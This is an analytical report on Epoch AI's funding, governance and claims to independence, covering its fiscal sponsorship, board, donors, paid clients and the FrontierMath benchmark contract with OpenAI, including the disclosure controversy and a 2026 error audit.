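# Epoch AI's funding, governance and claims to independence

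## What Epoch AI is and who governs it

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that gathers data on artificial intelligence and publishes most of it for free. It keeps databases of AI models, the chips that train them and the data centres that house those chips. It also builds and runs benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for measuring and comparing AI models. The best known is FrontierMath, a collection of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* dates the group's beginnings to 2021, when volunteers started collecting information on hundreds of machine learning models. Their 2022 paper on the computing power used to train AI did well, and that April they became an organisation, according to Epoch's impact report for 2022. By 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and was spending $5 million a year. Its impact report for 2025 (Epoch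 AI, 2026) counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports, including a Federal Reserve note and an International Energy Agency study.

Most people who quote these numbers cannot check them, so it matters whether Epoch is as independent as it says. Independence can mean at least four things, and an organisation may have one kind without the others. Legal independence depends on who owns the money, who employs the staff, and who can appoint or remove the people in charge. Financial independence depends on whether any single funder could end the organisation by withdrawing. Editorial independence is the freedom to decide what a publication says, whoever paid for it. Political independence means taking no side on what governments should do about AI.

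### Inside Rethink Priorities

Epoch was a project of Rethink Priorities from 2022 until it became legally independent in early 2025. Rethink Priorities is a California charity whose own research ranges from farmed shrimp to AI policy. It served as Epoch's fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that receives money, employs staff and carries legal responsibility for a project that is not yet a charity. The seven founders named their sponsor in *Announcing Epoch*, the 2022 post that introduced the group.

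A donor who wanted to support Epoch gave the money to its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and earmarked it for Epoch. Rethink Priorities already had 501(c)(3) status, the US tax status of a charity, so the gift could be tax-deductible. For a fee, it banked the money, put Epoch's researchers on its payroll, handled contracts and invoices, and answered to the tax authorities. Rethink Priorities told prospective projects in *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* that founders keep "autonomy and decision-making authority" while the sponsor provides fiduciary oversight, which means watching over the money on donors' behalf. In a testimonial on that page, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, credited the sponsor with freeing hundreds of hours that his team would otherwise have spent on operations.

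Rethink Priorities' accounts imply that the charity, rather than Epoch's founders, had final authority over Epoch's money. The notes to its *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor’s Report* for 2024 define "variance power" as legal ownership of a project's funds and ultimate authority over their use. Where Rethink Priorities held that power, it treated the project as one of its own programmes and included the project's income and spending in its own accounts. It included Epoch's money in those accounts. Donors' earmarks limited what it could do with that authority. Had it moved Epoch's grants to animal welfare, it would have risked having to give them back. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it ever overruled Epoch's researchers, though accounts would not usually record that.

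The clearest evidence that Rethink Priorities employed Epoch's leaders is the charity's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which lists them among its own paid staff. Sevilla appears as "CEO Epoch", with pay of $133,489. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, received $207,277, including a signing bonus of $62,860, which was more than anyone else listed, including the sponsor's own chief executive.

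Rethink Priorities did not report Epoch AI's costs separately. It reported $6.4 million in direct costs for the ten projects it said it supported in 2024, including Apollo Research, an AI safety group that one of Epoch's founders had started. Epoch said in its impact report that it spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, which implies about $2.9 million for 2024. If the two organisations counted costs in roughly the same way, Epoch accounted for a little under half of the $6.4 million.

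### The corporation and its first tax return

To leave its sponsor, Epoch needed its own legal entity, which is Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc., a Delaware corporation. It had registered in California by 2 December 2024, when María de la Lama, who ran Epoch's operations, signed the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024) on its behalf. She listed Besiroglu as chief executive, herself as secretary and chief financial officer, Sevilla as treasurer and Tom Davidson, an outside researcher, as vice president. She listed no directors. It is a little odd that Besiroglu headed the corporation on paper while Sevilla led Epoch in practice. This arrangement ended when Besiroglu left in 2025 to found the start-up Mechanize. According to Epoch AI, the group separated from its sponsor and began operating as an independent charity in early 2025.

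The corporation's first tax return therefore covers a year in which it barely operated. Siviq, a third-party site that republishes nonprofits' filings, has a copy on its page *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*. De la Lama signed the return on 17 November 2025. For 2024 the corporation reported $180,010 in revenue, with $80,010 from gifts and $100,000 from services. It spent $84,231, of which $51,115 went to contractors and the rest to things such as software, meals and a venue. It paid no salaries and ended the year with $95,779 in cash.

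These sums are much smaller than what Epoch AI says it raised. It reported $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40% more than in 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about $7.4 million. The figures differ because Epoch was still a project of Rethink Priorities, its sponsor, which received nearly all of the 2024 money and reported it as its own income.

A large transfer was also on its way at the end of the year. Rethink Priorities listed a grant of $3,080,000 to the new corporation on its 2024 return. Rethink Priorities uses accrual accounting, which records a grant when the charity commits to it, while the corporation used cash accounting, which records money when it arrives. Rethink Priorities' audited accounts show that it still owed $3,103,764 in grants at the end of December. It had also made a grant of $103,764 to the University of California that year. If that grant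 was unpaid, the remaining debt was $3,000,000, and Epoch would have received $80,000 of its $3,080,000. That is close to the $80,010 in gifts that the corporation reported.

That reconstruction is an inference, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. It also makes the copy on Siviq's site somewhat more credible, because the two sets of figures come from different filers with different accountants.

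Besides the unpaid $3 million grant, Rethink Priorities held $1,364,883 at the end of 2024 that donors had restricted to Epoch's work. The sponsor therefore held nearly $4.4 million meant for Epoch, while the corporation that now bears Epoch's name had less than $100,000. This makes the first return a very misleading guide to Epoch's finances, though not because of any error in it.

The $100,000 for services probably came from one client. Charities that claim public support on this basis must subtract anything a single customer pays above $5,000, and the corporation subtracted $95,000, according to the data on Siviq. Two large customers would have produced a smaller subtraction. The client's name is not public, but the figure means that the corporation was selling services before it had any employees of its own.

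The corporation's 2025 return will be far more informative than its first, which covered 2024. That year it could use Form 990-EZ, a short form for charities with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000. Because it received $10.3 million in 2025, it must file the full Form 990 for that year, which includes questions about the board that the short form omits. Siviq's list of filings stops at 2024, and neither an official copy of the 2024 return nor a 2025 return has turned up elsewhere.

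### Four directors, two of them staff

Epoch AI gained a board of directors when it became independent. In January 2026 it named four members: Sevilla, de la Lama, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Sevilla is the executive director and de la Lama is now chief operating officer, according to Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*, so half the board members are senior staff. A later team page, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists the same four names after the staff, and there is no sign of a change since.

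Both outsiders have worked for Epoch's largest funder, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Davidson has been connected to Epoch since its founding. *Announcing Epoch* thanks him as an adviser "from Open Philanthropy", which gave the group its first large grant in the same year. He has since left the grantmaker. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists him as a senior research fellow at the research organisation, with articles as recent as October 2026. His own web page, also titled *Tom Davidson*, mentions his seat on Epoch's board. He writes there about how fast AI might improve and whether a small group could use it to seize power, and Epoch's data bear directly on the first subject. He also once worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Epoch counted among its consulting clients in 2025.

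Cotra's ties are more recent. She led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on the strategy for its AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, still introduced her as a senior adviser there in an interview released after Open Philanthropy changed its name. The date she joined Epoch's board is not public, but she is absent from the officers and directors on the corporation's 2024 return, and Epoch named her as a director on 16 January 2026.

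Cotra's board seat and her job at Open Philanthropy may well have overlapped for part of 2025. Open Philanthropy made a large general grant to Epoch in April of that year. It is unknown whether Cotra was already on the board by then or had any part in the decision. The programme she had led funded technical safety research, and there is no evidence that Epoch's grants came from it. Still, when a funder's strategist sits on a grantee's board, both sides would normally disclose the link and its dates.

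She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, where she studies the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. METR is also a client, having paid Epoch to help build a software engineering benchmark. This does not make her a bad director. People who understand AI measurement well enough to supervise Epoch are scarce, and they tend to work for its funders, its clients or the companies it measures. The five advisers on the team page come from the same small field. Neil Thompson of MIT has advised Epoch since 2022, and Miles Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI until 2024. The other two are Virginia Blanton and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Advisers can offer opinions, but the board controls the organisation.

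If the board decides by simple majority, as most boards do, its two outsiders can block anything that needs its approval, such as a budget or a major contract, because the other two directors are not a majority. But the outsiders cannot pass anything on their own. To replace the executive director, or to order an outside review that he opposed, they would need the vote of de la Lama, who works under him. If directors must sit out decisions about their own jobs, the outsiders would outnumber de la Lama two to one in a vote on Sevilla's. Recusal would weaken the outsiders on other matters, since Davidson would be the only outsider voting with two members of staff if Cotra stepped aside from a vote on a METR contract.

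Limited time also restricts the board's oversight. The corporation's 2024 return listed Davidson as working one hour a week for it and Sevilla four, both unpaid. The corporation was then a nearly empty shell, and the outside directors may well give more time now. A part-time director can read the accounts, question executive pay and ask why Epoch accepted a certain client, but can't check how staff scored a model or chose which trend to publish in a given week. Epoch also took on 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025 alone. To learn of errors in scoring or in the choice of trends, the board has to rely on what Sevilla and de la Lama report, or on complaints from outside.

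Epoch also lost a layer of supervision when it left its sponsor, Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities had a board of eight voting members, four of whom it classed as independent, and an outside firm audited its accounts. It told the tax authorities that all staff and board members declared their conflicts of interest every year. Epoch's researchers were on its staff, so the rule covered them.

Epoch has published nothing comparable about itself. In its 2025 impact report, it directs readers to its funding page for information on conflicts of interest. On that page, *Our funding*, Epoch lists donors and clients and states that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. In a short "Conflict of Interest" paragraph on an older version, *Our Funding*, it acknowledged its contracts with AI labs and its shareholdings and declared its commitment to impartial research. These disclosures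 are useful, but neither version includes a policy that settles who must declare what, who judges the declaration and who then abstains. Neither includes the corporation's bylaws or mentions the directors' ties to Coefficient Giving and METR.

Some of this should become public anyway. A charity must state on the full Form 990 how many of its directors are independent, whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy and whether it enforces that policy. It must also report certain dealings with organisations connected to its directors. Rethink Priorities, for example, reported that one of its unpaid board members worked for the UK AI Security Institute, which had contracts with Rethink Priorities worth $357,351 in 2024. Cotra's post at METR would be a similar tie if METR was paying Epoch while she held the post and sat on Epoch's board. Asking to see Epoch's application for tax exemption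 would be quicker than waiting for its Form 990. US law requires a charity to show that application to members of the public, including any bylaws the charity has adopted.

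## Who donates to Epoch AI, and how much

Epoch AI has controlled its own money since it left Rethink Priorities in 2025, but one grantmaker supplies nearly all the donations it itemises. Its *Funders* page lists each gift of $70,000 or more, while an older version used a threshold of $100,000. The table lists every entry by date and uses the largest funder's name at the time.

| Date | Donor | Purpose | Amount |
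|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | General support | $1,960,000 |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | General support | $188,558 |
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | General support | $100,000 |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | General support | $6,922,565 |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | General support | $4,132,488 |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | Tracking biological AI models | $80,000 |
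| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | General support | $600,000 |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | General support | $400,000 |
| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Pilot for a new benchmark | $200,000 |
| March 2025 | Open Philanthropy | FrontierMath improvements | $70,000 |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | General support | $8,500,000 |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | Tracking biological AI models | $85,000 |
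| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | Robotics research | $100,000 |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | FrontierMath: Open Problems pilot | Not given |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Public Data Center Tracker | $2,740,000 |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | $195,000 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Compute budget | $600,000 |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | General support | $22,732,096 |
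| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | General support | $451,000 |

The amounts add up to $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million, or 96%. Its share was 93% up to the end of 2025. Its October 2026 grant is larger than everything it had given Epoch by then.

The 96% is a share of itemised donations, so it excludes Epoch's income from paid work, smaller gifts and the Schmidt Sciences grant, which has no published amount. That grant would have to be about $3.1 million to lower the share to 90%, which is a lot for a pilot. In its *2024 Impact Report*, Epoch AI put its typical project at between $100,000 and $1 million.

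In the same report, Epoch said it wanted new funders who would help it diversify. Some did arrive, but Coefficient Giving's grants grew faster. Other donors have given $2.2 million, all but $180,000 of it in 2025 or 2026. There may also be fewer of these donors than there appear to be. *Grant to Epoch AI*, a page on the grant-tracking site Longterm Wiki, places Tallinn's $600,000 in a 2024 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and names him as the source of the money. If the fund's two 2026 grants were also his, he accounts for more than half of the itemised donations from donors other than Coefficient Giving.

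### What the list leaves out

Epoch doesn't publish what it earns from clients, but subtracting itemised gifts from the total it raised gives a rough idea. Epoch said it raised $7 million "from donors and collaborators" and spent $3 million in 2024, then raised $10.3 million and spent $5 million in 2025. Itemised gifts came to $4.2 million in 2024 and just under $10 million in 2025, which leaves about $2.8 million and $0.35 million. Those remainders should cover paid work, gifts under $70,000 and the Schmidt grant. Small gifts probably account for little of this money, if the public donations on the *Epoch AI* page of Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, are typical. The five gifts there came to $5,975.

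The remaining $0.35 million for 2025 is implausibly small. Epoch counted 13 commissioned projects and consultations that year, so even if clients had paid all of that money, the average would be about $27,000. Yet Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and it leaves engagements under $30,000 off its list as too small. Either clients paid for some of the 2025 work in another year, or Epoch did not count the whole $8.5 million grant in 2025.

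Epoch has not explained whether "raised" means promised or received, and the dates of the grants are also uncertain. Epoch dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024, but Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, dates the award to February 2025 in *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*. With the later date, the 2024 remainder would rise to $6.9 million, and the itemised gifts for 2025 would exceed the total Epoch said it raised that year by $3.8 million.

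Combining 2024 and 2025 removes most of this problem, because both dates fall inside the period. Epoch raised about $17.3 million over the two years and itemised $14.2 million, so about $3.1 million, or 18%, came from other sources. That amount is higher if Epoch spread the $8.5 million grant over later years. Based on the combined totals, Open Philanthropy supplied about 73% of what Epoch raised.

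Without that grantmaker's money, Epoch would have had to shrink a great deal, since it took in roughly $4.6 million from everyone else over those two years and spent $8 million. Much of the $4.6 million also paid for particular projects and would not have kept free databases running. But Epoch raised about $9.3 million more than it spent, enough for nearly two years at the 2025 rate of spending if the money had all arrived. That surplus would have given it time to find other donors or cut staff, though most of it came from the same grantmaker.

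### What the funder wants from Epoch

Open Philanthropy made its grants to Epoch under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* says the group investigates machine learning trends and forecasts "transformative" AI, roughly meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy's stated aim for the 2023 grant was to understand the pace of progress and help forecast advanced AI and its economic effects. Epoch lists the $188,558 grant as general support, but Open Philanthropy's page for it, *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*, gives the narrower purpose of "worldview investigations" related to AI.

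Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's research to plan its own spending. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance and policy work, told Epoch AI that Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking depends heavily on when advanced AI is likely to arrive, and that its analysis of that timing often used numbers from Epoch's reports. Alexander Berger, the grantmaker's chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that, as transformative AI seemed to draw nearer, a central open question was whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on addressing the risks.

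This gives the funder a good reason to want accurate figures, since wrong ones could lead it to misallocate very large sums. It also gives Epoch an incentive to find that AI is advancing quickly, because such findings strengthen the case for a larger AI-risk budget, and Epoch is paid from that budget. There is no evidence that this incentive has affected Epoch's figures.

The funder also has political aims that Epoch says it doesn't share. In one review, Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing", described an organised lobby against safety regulation, and praised Epoch as a grantee of the AI governance and policy team. Epoch says it makes no policy recommendations. These positions are compatible, because a funder can believe that good data will help its case without asking anyone to argue it.

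### Influence without instructions

A grantmaker can shape research through the choice of topics, without asking for a particular result. In January 2026 Epoch AI named three studies it would start once funded: on the cost of running AI models, on shortages of training data, and on how people and businesses adopt AI. It also wanted larger donations to extend its satellite tracking of data centres to China and elsewhere. Two months later Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for a public data centre tracker. Epoch already tracked data centres and had wanted to do more, so the funder didn't impose the subject. But research that interests the main funder is more likely to happen, so readers will see many more charts on some subjects than on others.

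Hiring can have a similar effect. People worried about AI risk are more likely to know of a group that AI-risk donors support, and to apply there. The two outside directors' past work for Open Philanthropy suggests that this circle is small. Staff who already share a funder's assumptions can bring them to their work without any instruction from the funder.

According to *An update from Good Ventures*, Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, while planning to keep increasing its giving in most existing areas. The update contains no threat to Epoch, but it shows that grantees can lose this funder for reasons unrelated to their work. A researcher who knows this might hesitate to publish a result that makes the funder's strategy look foolish, for fear of losing the next grant.

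The form of the grants limits some of these pressures. Excluding the "worldview" grant, about 92% of Coefficient Giving's money was for general support, so Epoch could mostly choose its own projects. General support does much less to ease the fear of non-renewal, since a funder can decline to renew an unrestricted grant as easily as any other. The $4.13 million grant was for two years, however, which makes renewal less urgent. Epoch also publishes the amounts, so readers can judge how much it depends on the funder.

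The terms of the newest grants would help show how financially secure Epoch now is, but no grant pages for 2026 were found. At Epoch's 2025 rate of spending, the October grant would last about four and a half years. If it covers only two years, Epoch has the money to more than double its spending and will need another very large grant in 2028.

One fear is that all this tilts Epoch towards the views of people who worry about AI risk. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that "all camps" in Washington trust it, but this is weak evidence because Epoch chose which testimonials to print. The subject matter is more reassuring, because growth in computing power or the number of chips sold can be checked against other data, unlike a forecast of catastrophe.

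Still, overestimating the speed of AI progress would suit nearly everyone who pays Epoch. It would seem to confirm the fears of donors worried about AI, and it would make AI companies' products look better. In 2024, Epoch concluded that the growth of training runs could quite likely continue to 2030. A year later, in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, it again judged that the obstacles to continued growth could be overcome. The similar conclusions suggest that the source of funding made little difference, but they don't rule out a bias shared by both funders.

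### Does risk money help AI developers?

Some of Epoch's supporters worry that money meant to reduce AI risk ends up speeding up AI development. One donor wrote in a note on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* that better information could convince more people that AI matters and lead them to join the race, and could show companies that they were falling behind. He donated anyway because he thought that most people by then already believed AI was a big deal, and that the leading labs knew more about their position than Epoch could tell them. He also saw a benefit in a leader learning that it was ahead, and cited the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

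Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, but says it chooses them because their primary purpose is public understanding. The clearest overlap between grants and commissioned work is a $70,000 grant from March 2025 for FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had commissioned. According to the funder's description in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the grant paid for a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on some of the problems, and for testing whether the benchmark fully captured what models could do. A human baseline helps the public interpret scores, but developers also benefit from a better test of their models.

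That was a small sum, and Epoch says it normally aims to charge clients enough that donors don't subsidise them, and to put any profit into its public research. Epoch doesn't publish its prices, so outsiders can't tell whether it succeeds. Even clients who pay full price benefit from databases, staff and a reputation built with donors' money.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic, whose models Epoch compares with those of its rivals. Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so they would not profit personally from selling it. This comes from a New York Times report published the day Anthropic went public, excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels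 a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. How much of that stake he still has is unclear.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded an investment firm focused on AI in 2024. He arranged his grant to Epoch for a benchmark through Manifund, which lets chosen people direct money to projects. *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, published by Manifund, gives his reasons but omits the budget and details of the benchmark, because Epoch did not want competitors to build it first. He hoped the benchmark would help forecast automated AI research, and he planned to spend some of his time mentoring the pilot. He declared no conflicts of interest, but the form covered only his relationships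 with the grant's recipient, not any investments in AI companies. Forecasts of AI progress are useful to an investor, and a mentor would probably see results before the public, though nothing suggests that he used them for trading.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund AI evaluators, and that this undermines the evaluators' claims to independence whatever the donors intend. He was writing about a forum of evaluators that includes METR and did not name Epoch, but Epoch's funding follows the same route. Moving shares into a charitable vehicle doesn't satisfy him, because the connection remains. He borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict of interest.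 Knowing those details would perhaps not materially reduce trust in a count of data centres, but some readers might well want a second source for a close ranking of Anthropic's model against OpenAI's.

Anthropic's share price could also affect how much money donors have to give. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. She concluded that money for independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Whether this already applies to Epoch depends partly on whether the unnamed nonprofit pays for Coefficient Giving's grants. If it does, a fall in Anthropic's share price would leave less money for Epoch, which measures Anthropic's models.

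## Paid work for AI companies and the FrontierMath contract

Paid work makes Epoch less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but more than half of the paid projects it lists are for AI companies. A client also gets more control than most donors, because it chooses the research question and may own the results.

It isn't always clear which payments to Epoch are gifts and which are fees for work. Epoch lists Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, as a donor, but Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes what seems to be the work Sentinel Bio funded as a service for a client. Epoch gave that client a short private report and released the data publicly. Epoch also lists METR as a client but calls METR's money a grant.

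### Thirteen clients

Epoch AI names 13 clients on its funding page.

| Type | Client | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024/25); FrontierMath data audit (2026); verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems (2026) |
| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
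| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Governments | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (UK) | Analysis of chip generations (2025) |
| Investors | Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
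| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on reinforcement learning (2025) |
| Nonprofits and universities | METR | Building a software engineering benchmark (2025) |
| | EPRI, an energy research institute | Joint report on power demand for AI training (2024/25) |
| | AI Index, at Stanford | Joint report on the cost of AI development; study of AI applications (2024/25) |

Nine of the 17 entries on the list are for AI companies, and eight of those are for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models Epoch ranks against one another. The list leaves out some small jobs. It also leaves out prices, so one OpenAI contract could be worth more than all the government consultations together.

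Google DeepMind also paid for research that shaped how Epoch ranks AI models, including Google DeepMind's own. Models are often evaluated on different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. The "Rosetta Stone" paper, which Epoch wrote with researchers at the company, offers a way to put those scores on one scale. Epoch says this work helped it launch the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, and that it launched the index independently. Rivals can at least check the published method for bias, whereas Epoch couldn't show them the FrontierMath problems.

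### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, paid for the FrontierMath pilot. He is not on Epoch's donor or client lists, perhaps because the sum was too small. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems.

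More than 60 mathematicians helped build the benchmark. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a critical account, puts their pay at around $300 to $1,000, apparently per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would cost between $90,000 and $300,000. To prevent leaks, Epoch had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them into online editors. Many contributors did not know that OpenAI was entitled to a copy of the problems.

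Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024. None of the six leading models they had tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. Neither the announcement nor the first four versions of the accompanying paper named OpenAI. The acknowledgement and conflict-of-interest statement now at the foot of the announcement were added later.

On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which it said had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2%, according to the AI news site The Decoder. About seven hours earlier, Epoch had released a fifth version of the paper, which now thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The paper did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

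In January 2025, a contractor on the project wrote on LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role, and that Epoch had not told them even when o3 came out. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had told her they were unaware that OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part had they known. Besiroglu apologised on Epoch's behalf, and Epoch published its clarification later that month. Epoch had recruited the mathematicians and decided what to tell them, though Fortune (2025) described the affair as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" for OpenAI.

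### The terms of the contract

The contract itself isn't public, so its terms come from Epoch's own descriptions:

- OpenAI owns all 300 problems.
- OpenAI gets the statements of all 300 problems and the solutions to 250. The other 50 are the holdout set, whose solutions Epoch keeps back so that it can test models on problems to which no developer has the answers.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
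- Epoch may not give the problems or solutions to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission only before the o3 announcement.

The right to publish is the most important protection for Epoch's editorial independence, because it means OpenAI can't suppress a bad score. The naming rule weakened that independence, because for six weeks OpenAI controlled whether readers could learn who had paid for a benchmark on which it was about to announce a record.

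Epoch had not finished the holdout set when OpenAI announced that record. Besiroglu wrote in his apology as if Epoch already had one, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. The clarification confirmed Glazer's account.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had also agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems, but Epoch AI did not mention any such agreement in its clarification. A ban on training would still let OpenAI use the problems in other ways. For example, a developer can test each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible for o3, which OpenAI announced only six weeks after the benchmark's launch, but his statement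 does not cover later models.

### Why Epoch did not tell its contributors

Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its later clarification, Epoch put more of the blame on itself, saying that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

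Both statements can be true if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu had said that some mathematicians knew an AI lab was paying, though not which one. But a reader of his apology would have concluded that the contract was the main obstacle to disclosure, when Epoch could have told all the contributors from the start that an AI lab was paying. In June 2025 Sevilla wrote in *What is Epoch?* that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked. He called this disclosing "the OpenAI funding relationship", which is hard to reconcile with Besiroglu's statement that Epoch did not name the lab.

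It is still unclear whether Epoch could have told contributors that an unnamed company would receive their problems. Besiroglu said the contract forbade disclosing OpenAI's access, but the clarification covers only sponsorship. Many contributors may have cared more about OpenAI's access than about who paid.

### Contributors, rivals and readers

Contributors were harmed regardless of what OpenAI did with their work. Some might have refused to help an AI company measure and improve its models. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a charity than from a company. Once OpenAI had the problems, contributors could no longer make that choice, even if they received an apology.

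Unequal access harmed rival developers. OpenAI could test a model on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while other companies had to rely on Epoch to run the test. Google DeepMind and xAI have both paid Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities, and Google DeepMind's 2026 job was a test on FrontierMath. Epoch therefore earns money from a developer by testing its model on problems that a competitor owns. The contract allows this, and it is better for the public than a benchmark that only OpenAI could use, but OpenAI still has the answers.

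Readers had reason to doubt OpenAI's scores. The company had produced o3's 25.2% itself, on problems whose solutions it had. Glazer thought the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's test the following April gave a different result. Sevilla later acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results.

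Later results give some reassurance about OpenAI's access to the problems. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, of which two are public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, while Epoch holds out the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%). If access had inflated the score, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI has. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the matter, and the held-out problems may have been easier.

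### Epoch's promises and its later work

Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to make the same information public. In June it added that it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by offering any company access for a fee. It also said it would not release a benchmark without naming who funded it.

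With Tier 4, Epoch has kept its promise of disclosure, but access remains unequal. Epoch had already taken the commission by January, so the June promise about future benchmarks did not cover it. Epoch has been open about OpenAI's role but less explicit about who owns Tier 4. When explaining the first 300 problems, however, it called client ownership "typical of commissioned work". The Tier 4 holdout is stricter than the earlier one because Epoch withholds the statements of the 20 problems as well as the solutions.

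#### The 2026 audit

OpenAI was also the client for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath, which found far more errors than Epoch had expected. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the final figure was 42%.

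On 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3, the original set, and 12 in Tier 4, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It also removed five problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4, which left 338 of the 350.

The errors had made models look weaker than they were. The 12 June 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that scores had risen across the board while the rankings stayed similar. The errors therefore affected comparisons between companies less than claims about how much mathematics AI could do. Although OpenAI had paid for the audit, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

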